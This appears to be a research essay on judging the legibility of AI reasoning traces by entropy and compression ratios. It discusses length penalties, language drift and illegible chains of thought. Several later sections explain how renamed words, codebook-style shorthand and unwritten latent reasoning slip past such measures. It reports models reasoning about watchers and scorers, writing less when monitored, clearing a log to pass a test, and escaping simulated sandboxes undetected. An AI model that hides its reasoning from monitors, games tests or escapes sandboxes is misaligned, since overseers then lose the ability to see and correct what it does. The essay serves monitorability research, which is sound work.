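Another way to control for length is to sample passages from the longer text that are as short as the shorter one. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) studied 223 records of AI models attempting software tasks. A language model had explained in ordinary prose what went wrong in each attempt, and the researchers replaced these explanations with short codes from a fixed list. The frequency entropy fell from 8.36 to 4.29 bits per token. Since a short text has a lower maximum entropy, the researchers also measured samples of the prose that were as short as the coded versions. Those still had between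 7.4 and 8.1 bits per token, so length accounts for at most about one bit of the four-bit difference. Sampling passages from Sonnet's traces that are as short as Astra's would similarly show how much of the gap in zlib ratio remains.

The example also shows that shorthand can have low entropy. The coded notes had about half the entropy per token of the prose, even though nobody could read them without the list of codes. The codes come from a small set and recur often, so they are easy to predict even for someone who does not know what they mean.

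### Two readings of a high ratio

Researchers who want models to use less computation treat a low ratio as a fault. Wu and colleagues list higher ratios as better. Kaiser and colleagues suggest loop detection, length limits or earlier stopping for models whose traces compress too well. This advice is sensible for a model that repeats the same item of clothing for pages, since the repetition helps neither the model nor a reader.

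*Reasoning as Compression* (2026) trains models to reason in fewer tokens and measures the surprisal of their traces with a frozen reference model. The original traces contain long stretches that the reference model predicts almost perfectly, while in the shortened traces surprisal mostly stays above 0.2 nats (about 0.3 bits) per token. The paper interprets this as the removal of filler, but surprisal would also rise if the trained model had begun to use words in unusual ways.

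A rising ratio can be a sign that traces are becoming harder for people to read. Luo and colleagues praise Astra's efficiency but describe its style as "optimized more for compact internal information transfer" than for human readers, and they found that some weaker models made less use of its traces. Anthropic was likewise commenting on how hard Claude Mythos 5's reasoning was to interpret when it remarked that the reasoning had become denser.

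*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) shows that the two standards can rank models very differently. The researchers measured redundancy in 84,396 traces from twelve open models by comparing the meaning of each sentence with those before it. GPT-OSS-120B had the least redundant traces, and Kimi-K2-Thinking came eleventh. They then tested how well weaker models could solve the same problems when given partial traces. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first on this test and GPT-OSS-120B eleventh, though not every model's ranking reversed as completely.

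Both readings of the ratio can be right, but for different changes in the text. The ratio rises when a model stops looping, which makes its trace easier to read. It may rise again if the model also drops linking words, repeated definitions and second checks, which makes the trace harder to follow. Wu and colleagues' increase from 0.356 to 0.423 could reflect both kinds of change. They report that earlier versions of their model often revisited results they had already reached, which wastes computation if the results are right but gives a reader another chance to catch a mistake if they are wrong.

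The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* notes that very low compression ratios can indicate repetition and very high ones can indicate randomness, but Zyphra sets only a lower limit. To watch for gibberish, it counts tokens from the last tenth of the model's numbered vocabulary, where rarely used tokens tend to be.

Proposals for monitoring legibility rely on graders instead of compression ratios. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) has a language model give each trace two scores from 0 to 4, one for whether a person could understand the text and one for whether it includes all the steps to the answer. A trace in a foreign language could score badly on the first and perfectly on the second. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers publish average legibility scores on the same scale for different types of task,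 after checking the grader against human ratings. According to that paper, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already report evidence about legibility, but they define it differently, and only Google DeepMind's figures match the proposed measure.

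## Does outcome-based reinforcement learning make reasoning text denser?

Few researchers have checked whether outcome-based reinforcement learning makes reasoning text denser, and their results do not fit well with the prediction that it does. The prediction comes from the length penalty that developers often subtract from the reward, because long traces take a lot of compute. A model that fits the same reasoning into fewer tokens then scores higher, so the information in each token should rise over a long training run.

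In its simplest form, a reward with a length penalty is

reward = c − λ · T

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, T is the number of tokens in the response, and λ is the price of a token. Suppose a model's traces average 1,000 tokens with a surprisal of 2 bits each. The model could halve T by writing 500 tokens of 4 bits each, which would be denser text. It could also stop checking its answers twice and write 500 tokens of 2 bits each. If the answer is still correct, both changes earn the same reward. A length penalty therefore favours shorter text, and writing more densely is only one way to shorten it.

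### Lower entropy in a reasoning model

In 2025, a researcher ran a quick test of the prediction on two versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. One had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and the other was instruction-tuned. Both had the same prompts and settings, except that the researcher told the instruction-tuned version to think before answering so that it would also produce a trace. The researcher then measured the traces' frequency entropy, which depends only on how often each token occurs.

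The reasoning model's traces had about 0.7 bits per token less entropy than the other version's. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the traces again had markedly lower entropy than ordinary answers, text by the untuned base model, and traces that an older instruction-tuned Qwen model wrote on request.

The researcher considered this weak evidence. Text for users contains varied adjectives and other decoration, which raises frequency entropy without conveying much, so the reasoning model may have just dropped it. Frequency entropy can also be high when the writer could predict every word, as when reciting the Bible from memory.

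Length probably doesn't explain the gap. Reasoning models usually write longer traces, and longer texts tend to have higher frequency entropy, so a difference in length would be more likely to hide the gap than to create it. A more serious problem is that frequency entropy barely responds to a telegraphic style. If a token makes up a share p of a text with frequency entropy H, deleting every copy of it changes the entropy to

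H_new = (H − h) / (1 − p), where h = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Suppose that "the" makes up 5% of the tokens and H is 8 bits. Then h is 0.29 bits and H_new is 8.12 bits, so dropping the word entirely would add only 0.12 bits per token. A switch from varied prose to the same few digits and variable names could easily outweigh that gain. Shorthand can therefore lower frequency entropy, as it did when researchers replaced prose notes on failed software tasks with a small set of codes.

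The researcher suggested that entropy might follow a J-shaped curve during training. It would first fall as the model dropped decorative text that earned no reward. Once only useful text was left, the model could shorten its traces further only by packing more information into each token, and entropy would rise. On this view, the Qwen3 models had not yet reached the rising part of the curve.

Testing this requires a series of saved versions of the model, called checkpoints, from a single training run. The researcher found no public series and could not afford a run with enough pressure on length. The series would need to begin before reinforcement learning and continue well after the model had made the easy cuts in length. Every checkpoint would have to solve the same problems. The surprisal of equal-length windows under a fixed outside model would be a useful second measure because it accounts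 for word order.

Developers do have such checkpoints. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* compares OpenAI's o3 with two other checkpoints, at least one of them from late in reinforcement learning, but it studies how the models reason about their rewards, not how densely they write.

### What happens under a length penalty

*Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a controlled test by switching a length penalty on and off in the same model. The model attempts each problem several times. If every attempt is correct, those longer than the median are penalised, with the largest penalty for the longest. If any attempt is wrong, only correctness counts, so the model isn't penalised for long reasoning on problems it cannot yet solve reliably.

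Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained for 150 steps without the penalty, 15 steps with it, and another 145 without it. Responses became 21% shorter under the penalty, then recovered to 10% below their original length. After a second round, responses were only 3% shorter than at the start, and accuracy was more than one point higher.

During the shortening phases, the model began to write in fragments such as "cosine even, sine odd" and mix formulas with pieces of sentences. It largely returned to fuller language once the length penalty was gone. The word "but" also became rarer and then recovered, both in total and as a share of all tokens. This suggests that the terse style came from the length penalty rather than the reward for correct answers. But Li and colleagues described the style from reading one model's output and did not measure its density. Compressing equal-length windows from each phase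 would show whether the terse text was denser.

In *ExpThink*, Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a different kind of savings. Their software stores the shortest correct solution the model has produced for each problem. A correct response earns a full point if it is no more than 10% longer than that solution, and half a point otherwise. A wrong response earns nothing.

To see what the model had stopped writing, the study counted nine markers of hesitation or second thoughts, including "wait", "but" and "hmm". The total fell by 78.8% and the number of reasoning steps by 63.1%, while accuracy rose from 50.3% to 52.3%. These counts cover whole traces, so part of the fall in markers reflects shorter traces. But the markers fell by more than the steps did, so the average step contained about 43% fewer of them. This probably reflects a change in content more than in wording, because when the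 model leaves out an abandoned line of reasoning, it also leaves out the "wait" that ended it.

Bian and colleagues also varied the reward for correct but long responses. The table shows the results for their smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on MATH-500.

| Reward for a correct but long response | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.0% | 4,636 |
| 0.7 | 84.8% | 2,343 |
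| 0.5 | 82.2% | 1,417 |
| 0.3 | 70.4% | 651 |
| 0 | 43.6% | 314 |

The model could write less than a third as much text without becoming less accurate. Under stronger pressure to be brief, its accuracy fell sharply, which would not have happened if it had learned to fit the same reasoning into fewer tokens. The last row exaggerates the effect because a long correct response there earns no more reward than a wrong one, so training favors correct answers less.

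Li and colleagues saw a similar collapse whenever they kept the penalty on for too long. The model eventually gave wrong answers immediately, with no reasoning. They attribute this to the penalty applying only to problems that the model always solves, so a model that fails avoids it. In both studies, the model under extreme pressure left out reasoning it needed, rather than writing more densely as the J-shaped curve predicts.

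Without a penalty, reinforcement learning can make traces longer and more repetitive. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model to reason without any human-written examples. In the first stage, they added up the training signal over every token, so long correct responses counted for more than short ones. The traces grew very long, with redundant steps and circular arguments. The researchers then retrained the original base model on the shortest correct traces, after the model had removed passages it classified as redundant. From then on, they divided each response's signal by its length. Two training runs with the same reward for correct answers can therefore push length in different directions, depending on whether the signal is divided by response length.

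Wu and colleagues' comparison on school arithmetic is still the clearest evidence that training for brevity raises density. It covers only the original and final models, so it cannot show whether density fell at first during training, as the J-shaped curve predicts.

### Drift as distance from human language

Sullivan and Koller ask a different question: how far can training move a model away from human language? They call this language drift and define it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits that a reader needs because of wrong expectations. If P is the distribution of traces and answers that people would write for a problem x, and π is the model's distribution, then

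drift(π) = average over problems x of D(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))

Nobody can calculate this, because nobody knows P. Sullivan and Koller use it to prove three theorems.

1. Outcome-based reinforcement learning puts no upper limit on drift. For the proof, they imagine a model that increasingly writes the trace people would be least likely to write, followed by the right answer. Its reward never falls below its starting value, while its drift grows without limit.

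2. Supervised fine-tuning does have an upper limit. They assume that each checkpoint predicts the training examples at least as well as the one before. Those examples are a fixed distance from human language, so a model that keeps predicting them well can only move so far away.

3. Any cap on drift also caps the reward. For every limit on drift there is a looser limit that allows a higher expected reward.

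The first theorem shows only that drift is possible. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this and cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model.

The definition also measures the mismatch in an unhelpful direction for monitoring. It treats people as the writer and the model as the reader, whereas a monitor has to read what the model writes. Suppose people write like Shannon's four-letter source and a model writes only the letter A. The drift is infinite, because the model never produces the B, C or D that people sometimes use. But a person reading the model's text sees no unfamiliar letters and needs only 1 bit per letter, so the opposite divergence, D(π ‖ P), is only 1 bit.

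### How far the third theorem reaches

The drift in the proof of the third theorem can come entirely from the answers, so the theorem does not establish Sullivan and Koller's conclusion that developers can't keep traces monitorable without giving up performance.

Suppose that people solve a problem correctly 60% of the time, and that a model writes exactly the same traces as people do, equally often. To keep the calculation simple, assume there is only one wrong answer and that its probability does not depend on the trace. If the model gives the wrong answer with probability w, then

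drift = 0.6 · log₂(0.6 / (1 − w)) + 0.4 · log₂(0.4 / w)

| Model's error rate (w) | Drift (bits) |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0 |
| 4% | 0.92 |
| 0.4% | 2.22 |
| 0.04% | 3.54 |

The drift grows without limit as the model makes fewer mistakes, even though the wording of its traces has not changed. Because people make mistakes, a cap on drift would prevent the model from becoming perfectly accurate.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come from the answers alone but argue that it still counts. On a problem that people nearly always get wrong, a model with human-like traces would write bad reasoning followed by right answers, so the reasoning could no longer mean what it seems to mean. But the model could also write, in plain English, the correct solution that one person in a thousand would find. That trace would be unusual but readable, and the definition would still count it as drift.

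Sullivan and Koller point out that the theorem also doesn't show how much reward would be lost under a given cap, and they have not yet tested it experimentally. They mention one practical case, in which DeepSeek penalised its model for mixing languages and the traces became more readable but performance fell. This is better evidence of a trade-off than the theorem, though it concerns only one kind of penalty.

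### Drift on unfamiliar problems

Sullivan and Koller tested whether drift occurs mainly when a model has to learn something new. They trained three small base models on school arithmetic, with five runs of reinforcement learning and five of supervised fine-tuning for each model. Qwen2.5-1.5B could already solve about 61% of the problems but often went on to invent and answer more questions, so most of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma 3 1B could solve very few and had to learn how.

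The researchers couldn't measure drift directly, so they measured how well other models could follow the traces. Three small instruction-tuned models read the first 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of a trace, without seeing the problem, and guessed its final answer. A guess counted if it matched that answer, even if that answer was wrong. In a second test, the readers were the other four runs of the same model with the same type of training.

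In the table, a negative difference means that the readers followed the traces from reinforcement learning less well than those from supervised fine-tuning.

| Model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning | Difference for outside readers | Difference for sibling runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
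| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

The pattern fits the hypothesis, and it held among checkpoints with similar accuracy. But the task was familiar to only one model, Qwen, which differs from the others in many ways besides its arithmetic. The readers were also small models, not people, and their success depends partly on where the answer appears, since it is easier to guess when the trace states it early.

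Sullivan and Koller take the results for sibling runs as evidence that each run of reinforcement learning developed its own usage. If so, even a model with the same training might be a poor monitor. The traces may instead have been harder for any reader to follow, since the outside models had trouble with them too. Having each model read both its own traces and its siblings' would help distinguish these explanations. If a model followed its own traces much better than its siblings could, that would suggest its run had developed its own usage.

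### Drift without density

Drift and density can change independently. In one of the problems, John buys two pairs of shoes for each of his three children at $60 a pair, and the task is to find the total. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama wrote "He bought 2 * 3 = 6 pairs" and then multiplied by 60. After reinforcement learning, its trace began "The shoes for John's 3 children are 2 pairs of shoes" and used the word "shoes" eight times before reaching the same answer.

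The first trace, which imitates human writing, is terser than the second. The second has moved away from human writing, but it is wordy and repetitive, so a file compressor could greatly shrink a long text in this style. Gemma's traces after reinforcement learning include a similar case, where the model wrote "Chicken sausages are 38" twice in a row. Training gave both models little reason to be brief, because it capped responses at 256 tokens but had no length penalty.

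Text can also become denser without its words changing meaning. This may have happened when Bian and colleagues' model stopped writing "wait" and stopped abandoning half-finished attempts. A change in density therefore does not show whether the meanings of words have drifted.

### Is drift the default?

In a 2026 online discussion, several researchers argued about whether models drift when developers do nothing to prevent it. The argument began with an essay about DeepSeek V3.2, whose training included a length penalty. On puzzles about the order of events named after animals, the model's traces became terser as they went on, with fewer forms of "to be" and no spaces after commas.

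The abbreviations made the text slightly longer in tokens, the unit the length penalty applies to, even though they shortened it in bytes and look like the beginning of a compressed language. For example, "Dg" takes two tokens while "Dog" takes one, and a 92-token passage in this style took only 89 tokens with the full words restored. The essay concludes that the model was imitating people's hurried notes in its training data. It also cites a Chinese phrase in another trace with a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one, a typical slip for someone typing on a phonetic keyboard.

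Researchers who think drift is the default replied that a model can become hard to follow without inventing a language, just as people's hurried notes are often unreadable to anyone else. Their main evidence comes from OpenAI's o3, which is known for using odd words in its traces. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied part of o3's reinforcement learning from before its safety training. Metagaming, or reasoning about how someone will score or oversee the model, increased over this period. Those who cite the work say some terms also took on new meanings. OpenAI warns that metagaming may not stay legible in the trace as training continues.

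*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) tested 14 models and found that DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases into their traces, while Claude models were more legible. R1-Zero is the most relevant to this question because DeepSeek trained it without first showing it examples of readable reasoning.

The sceptics accept that o3's traces are strange but think this reflects OpenAI's training history. Models from Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others write more readable traces, and some of these models are more capable than o3. OpenAI's later models share some of o3's odd words, perhaps because OpenAI trained them on o3's traces, in which case the shared words are not independent evidence. Some sceptics also doubt Jose's results because they have read many traces from the same models and found them easy to follow. They think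 readability depends on the text a model learns from before reinforcement learning, and that current training allows traces to become either more or less readable.

Both sides have trouble explaining the readable models. Those who expect drift say that developers may have put pressure on the traces, directly or by accident. For example, the program that scored some of Anthropic's models could sometimes see their traces. The sceptics object that an undisclosed countermeasure could explain away any readable model, which makes the theory untestable. Pressure also does not always help, and participants on both sides agree that OpenAI's later safety training, which acted directly on o3's traces, seems to have made them more repetitive.

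Tang and colleagues describe in detail how they trained Ring-Zero, which, like R1-Zero, started without examples of human reasoning. They warn that the simplest version of this approach often produces traces that are hard to read, but the finished model divided its work under headings such as "Step 1" without being rewarded for it. Another language model compared its traces with those of four other reasoning models on 90 competition problems and usually judged Ring-Zero's easier to follow. The judge was not a human reader, and the researchers had retrained Ring-Zero on edited traces partway through. Still, the result suggests that a model can remain fairly readable without human-written examples, and that the details of its training matter a great deal.

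The evidence from o3 strongly suggests that outcome-based training can change what words mean. It is still unclear whether this happens by default. Finding out would require checkpoints from several developers and a record of every way training acted on the traces. Measuring entropy on those checkpoints would not be enough, because a word can take on a new meaning without changing in frequency.

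## What kinds of unreadable reasoning does a compression ratio miss?

A compression ratio misses any change that gives words new meanings but leaves the pattern of the text the same. It also misses reasoning that a model never writes down. Loops and nonsense push the ratio in opposite directions, so a trace that contains both can have a normal ratio.

### Renaming does not change entropy

Suppose a writer chooses symbol x with probability p(x), then swaps it for another symbol according to a fixed list f. The list never gives two symbols the same replacement. The replacement f(x) then turns up exactly as often as x did, so the entropy formula adds up the same terms under new labels:

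H(f(X)) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) = H(X)

The list also turns each string of N symbols into exactly one other string with the same probability, so the entropy rate and the redundancy stay the same.

A reader who knows the old usage but not the list can understand the original text but not the new one. Both texts have the same entropy, so any rule based on entropy alone must classify both as readable or both as unreadable, and it will be wrong about one of them even if the entropy is estimated more accurately.

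File compressors behave almost the same way. Here are two versions of a line that a model might write while working on a programming task:

`The test checks the log. If the log is empty, the test passes, so clear the log.`

`The test checks the fep. If the fep is empty, the test passes, so clear the fep.`

Each version has 80 characters. With its fixed table, DEFLATE encodes either one as 50 literals and 5 pointers, which take up 61 bytes, a ratio of 0.76. In a longer trace, the compressor would build its own table, and the letters of "fep" might take a few bits more or less than those of "log". Most of that difference would come from the first "fep", because the compressor can copy the later ones.

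A reader of the first version can see that the model plans to erase a record to pass a test. The second version has the same logic, so a reader could confirm that the conclusion follows but would not know what the model is about to erase. That omission might not matter much in a mathematics problem, but when someone is looking for misconduct, the word for what will be erased is the most important one in the line.

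An invented word like "fep" looks odd, but if the model had written "cup" instead, a reader might take the line literally and not suspect a code. A language model used as a compressor would probably assign a low probability to the first "cup" or "fep", which would raise the cross-entropy a little, but it would soon assign the word a higher probability as it recurred.

### Telegraph codebooks

Nineteenth-century merchants used codes like this every day. Telegraph companies charged by the word, so publishers sold codebooks in which a single word stood for a whole phrase. Only someone with the right book could read the message.

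Unlike simple renaming, a phrase code also shortens the text, which changes its density. Some later codebooks used five-letter codewords. Picking one phrase out of 100,000 takes log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits, so a five-letter codeword can carry up to 3.3 bits per letter, about three times the usual estimate for English. A compression ratio would show that such a telegram was dense, but it would be the same for a merchant with the codebook and a clerk without it.

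Older codebooks often used ordinary words as codewords, so a transmission error could go unnoticed. In 1887 Frank Primrose, a wool dealer in Philadelphia, sent his agent in Kansas a telegram that included the words "bay all kinds quo". In their code "bay" meant "I have bought", and "quo" meant 500,000 pounds of wool. The telegraph company delivered "buy all kinds quo". The agent read "buy" as plain English and started buying. Primrose lost more than $20,000, and in 1894 the US Supreme Court limited the company's liability to the price of the telegram, $1.15.

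In Morse code the letters A and U differ by a single dot, so a small transmission error could turn one codeword into another. The wrong message was as long as the right one, about as compressible, and made as much sense to its reader. Compilers of later codebooks chose codewords that differed in at least two letters, so that a mistake in one letter would produce a word that wasn't in the book. This redundancy protected the book's owner from errors but didn't help an outsider understand the message.

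### The vocabulary of o3

Some of the odd words in the reasoning traces of OpenAI's o3 are easy to find, while others look ordinary. For a 2025 paper on training models not to scheme, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI compared word frequencies in o3's traces with those in general web text. "Overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in the traces. The odd words were more common when o3 answered graduate-level science questions than in tests for scheming, so they are not limited to traces about deception.

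A compressor could easily miss a word like "overshadow". Suppose it occurs once in every ten million words on the web. Using it 60,000 times as often would mean six times in every thousand words. A thousand words of English take up about 6,000 bytes and compress to roughly 2,100. Adding "overshadow" six times adds 66 bytes to the text but perhaps only 20 or 25 to the compressed file, because each copy after the first needs only a pointer of about three bytes. The ratio therefore stays at about 0.35.

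Comparison with web text works well for "overshadow", "disclaim" and "illusions", but much less well for words whose meaning has changed. OpenAI tracked "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" through part of o3's reinforcement learning. The model rarely used these words at first but later used them more often, and a growing share of the uses referred to whoever or whatever might be monitoring or scoring the model, rather than to anything in the task. The researchers needed extensive manual review to spot these terms. A word count can show that "scoreboard" has become more common, but someone has to read the sentences to see that it no longer refers to a game.

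METR noticed that GPT-5 sometimes wrongly named Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, as the source of an evaluation. OpenAI points out that this may not be a simple mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything related to safety or evaluation. In five tests of o3, the name appeared more often than "OpenAI". Some uses came up when the model was recalling similar tasks that it may have imagined. Even in the test with the highest rate, the word appeared only about once every 2,900 tokens. That is far too rare to affect a compression ratio, although the word may help a reader see whether the model is treating the task as a test.

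Even careful readers can't make sense of some of these traces. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that the traces depend so heavily on the model's own vocabulary that they are "compatible with many mutually exclusive stories" about why the model did what it did. One trace contains the phrase "They can inspect vantage of conversation". A reader can guess that the model is worried about someone watching, but can't tell what "vantage" adds.

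Foreign words can have a similar effect. Apollo Research found that 0.55% of the tokens in the traces of GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI programming model, were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. Many fit the meaning of the English sentence around them, so a bilingual reader would have little trouble, but other readers would miss an occasional word. A two-character Chinese word takes six bytes, about as much as a typical English word with its space, so swapping one for the other hardly changes the file's size.

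### Loops and nonsense can cancel out

Loops affect the ratio much more than odd words do. In one trace that researchers have discussed online, an OpenAI model wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times before moving on. At six bytes per word, the 13 repeats take up about 1,090 bytes, which DEFLATE can store as five pointers totaling about 11 bytes.

Nonsense made of unrelated words has the opposite effect, because the compressor finds few phrases to copy. The two can balance exactly. Suppose that ordinary reasoning compresses to a ratio of 0.35, a loop to 0.02 and a jumble of unrelated words to 0.50:

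| Part of the trace | Original bytes | Compressed bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 6,800 | 2,380 |
| Loop | 1,000 | 20 |
| Unrelated words | 2,200 | 1,100 |
| Whole trace | 10,000 | 3,500 |

The ratio for the whole trace is 0.35, the same as if all of it were ordinary reasoning, though nearly a third of it is useless to a reader. Compressing short windows separately would reveal both the repetition and the nonsense, but only if each window contains mostly one kind of text. That condition fails for a phrase such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", which o3 learned to write, because it mixes repetition and nonsense within five words.

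The meaning of "watchers" changed before o3's later safety training, which seems to have caused the model's extreme repetition. If OpenAI had plotted compression ratios over the whole of o3's training, the loops would probably have produced a clear drop near the end. The plot would not have shown the earlier change in meaning, which matters more to anyone who wants to know what the model is thinking about.

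### Does illegible text help the model?

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* provides some evidence that models don't ignore the nonsense in their traces. Jose found that models whose reasoning contained random words and foreign characters still gave coherent answers. But when Jose truncated traces at a threshold of legibility and had a model continue from what was left, accuracy fell by 53%.

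This suggests that the model had been using the text Jose removed. But removing readable text also lowers accuracy, as Candussio and colleagues found when they deleted sentences at random. The strongest test would therefore compare this drop in accuracy with the drop from removing an equal amount of readable reasoning at the same point in the trace. Jose considers several explanations for the unreadable text, including deliberately hidden messages, useless leftovers and other artefacts of training.

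Jose also found that traces became less legible as questions got harder, and that larger models tended to be less legible than smaller ones trained in the same way. Both findings make a compression ratio harder to interpret. Random words and foreign characters should push the ratio up, but harder questions also lead to longer traces, which pushes it down. A developer could see the ratio fall on the hardest problems, conclude that the model was writing more redundantly, and miss that people could no longer follow its reasoning.

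Sceptics who usually find R1's traces clear have looked for other explanations of these results, such as that the companies hosting these open models served faulty versions. Jose responded to this suggestion, and at least one participant in the discussion thinks the response rules it out as a full explanation. Another still thinks the results do not hold up.

DeepSeek reported, independently of Jose's measurements, that R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed languages. It trained R1 on readable examples partly for that reason, so R1's usual clarity is weak evidence about how readable traces are without such training. The disagreement about R1 is over how often illegible passages occur, and a new sample of traces from a carefully checked copy of the model could settle it. The accuracy experiment would still need a better comparison.

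### Reasoning that the model never writes down

A model also computes a great deal between one token and the next. If it solves part of a problem there, the trace can be short, plain and readable but still leave out the reasoning that led to the answer, and no measurement of the text can recover that reasoning.

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their co-authors measured how much models can do without a trace. They gave 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), questions from 43 collections and prevented them from writing any reasoning before the answer. For each model, they estimated how long a person would need for a question the model gets right half the time. This time was about three minutes for GPT-5.5, and it has doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019 (95% interval 167 to 691 days).

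The researchers also measured difficulty by the fewest tokens another model, o3-mini, needed to answer a question correctly across eight attempts. By this measure, GPT-5.5 could answer questions without written reasoning that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens. Some of the human times are estimates by Claude Opus 4.7, and some questions test memory more than reasoning. But a model that normally writes out its reasoning may do unusually badly when it has to answer immediately, so Ward and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound. They measured what models can do without written reasoning, and do not claim that current models hide their reasoning.

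Newer results point to a much larger capacity, at least in mathematics. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, presents evidence in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

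According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems without writing any working that would take strong competition students an estimated 40 minutes. The best model AISI had tested before reached about 6 minutes. At the pace Ward and colleagues measured, that increase would take nearly three years. The two studies used different problems and compared the models with different people, so the 40 minutes is not directly comparable to the three minutes for GPT-5.5.

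An entropy measure other than the entropy of the trace helps to predict how much a model can reason without writing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to lower perplexity in the base model, the model before any training to reason, so a model that predicts text better tends to be able to do more without a trace. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the cross-entropy in bits per token. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for this link and argues that every leading developer should publish the relationship for its own models.

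OpenAI found that some changes in architecture also improve a model's ability to reason without writing a trace. According to news reports that draganover cites, Astra is a looped Transformer, which sends information through the same layers several times. That would let the model take more steps in sequence before it writes anything, and it would weaken the argument that a long chain of reasoning has to pass through the text.

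This may also explain why Astra's traces are terse. When Astra wrote `verify420261 /1014161 yes.`, it may have done the division without writing the steps. If so, a reader who expands every abbreviation in the line still won't find any steps to check.

Models can also leave specified content out of their reasoning when asked to. 凤凰网 reports that recent models do this better than earlier ones but still struggle to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only explicit instructions and has no figures on how often models omit content in ordinary use. A trace with one topic missing could have a normal compression ratio, since the remaining sentences are written in the usual way.

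In OpenAI's tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored. A developer could mistake the resulting rise in compression ratio for shorthand when the model is just writing less.

If the reasoning text becomes less informative, monitors have to rely more on what a model does. AISI's results suggest that actions are a poor substitute for readable reasoning for now. In the weakest of its simulated sandboxes (isolated environments that restrict what a model can do), a monitor saw the model's actions but not its reasoning. An early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped undetected in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, and the monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complex actions.

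### When redundancy gives a code away

A compressor cannot detect renaming, but the patterns that remain can help an outsider work out the code. In a 1949 paper on secrecy systems, Shannon calculated how much text this takes. In a simple substitution cipher, the writer replaces each letter of the alphabet with a fixed substitute. There are 26! ways to do this, or about 4 × 10²⁶, so the key that identifies the right one is log₂ 26! = 88.4 bits long.

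Suppose a codebreaker tries every key on a message of N letters. There are 26ᴺ possible strings of that length, or about 2^(4.7N). If English has an entropy of 1.5 bits per letter, only about 2^(1.5N) of them make sense. The redundancy is the difference, 3.2 bits per letter, and the chance that a wrong key produces sensible text is about 2^(−3.2N). Multiplying this by the number of keys gives

wrong keys that still make sense ≈ 2^(88.4 − 3.2N)

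The number falls to one when N is 88.4 / 3.2, or about 28 letters. Beyond that point the codebreaker should find only one sensible solution. Halving the redundancy doubles the amount of text needed:

| Length of message (letters) | Wrong keys left, 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter | Wrong keys left, 1.6 bits of redundancy per letter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22 million | about 10¹⁷ |
| 28 | 0.4 | 13 trillion |
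| 40 | almost none | 22 million |
| 56 | almost none | 0.4 |

If the text had no redundancy at all, every key would produce a sensible message, and the codebreaker could never choose between them.

Shannon's formula is a rough guide. *Revisiting Unicity Distance* (Lin, 2024) tested it on passages from six known novels and found that 18 letters were enough to identify more than 99% of them. This is partly because a short passage does not use the whole alphabet, so many of the "wrong" keys differ from the right one only in letters that never appear. Knowing which novels the passages could come from also helps. Simple models based on the frequencies of short letter sequences predicted the results much better than the formula did.

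The same reasoning applies to a private word in a trace. Suppose the word could stand for any of 32,768 ordinary words and the reader has no idea which, so the key is 15 bits. If each sentence containing the word fits only one in 32 of the remaining candidates, it supplies 5 bits, and three sentences are enough. If the sentences are terser and supply only 2.5 bits each, the reader needs six. Density therefore affects whether a reader can learn a code, because the words a model drops are often ones that would have helped the reader work out what the remaining words mean.

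This calculation assumes that each sentence provides a new clue. In the "fep" example, a reader learns that it is something a test can check, that it can be empty, and that the model can clear it. A log, a cache and a queue all fit that description. Three sentences that overlap this much may leave the reader with several candidates, and knowing the task would help more than a fourth sentence of the same kind.

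A compression ratio is a poor measure of how many such clues a text contains. A loop that repeats "disclaim" can lower the ratio almost to zero without adding any clues, because repeating the word doesn't make it easier to interpret. Many of the clues come from grammar and meaning, which DEFLATE mostly doesn't detect, so the text that helps a codebreaker most may barely affect the ratio.

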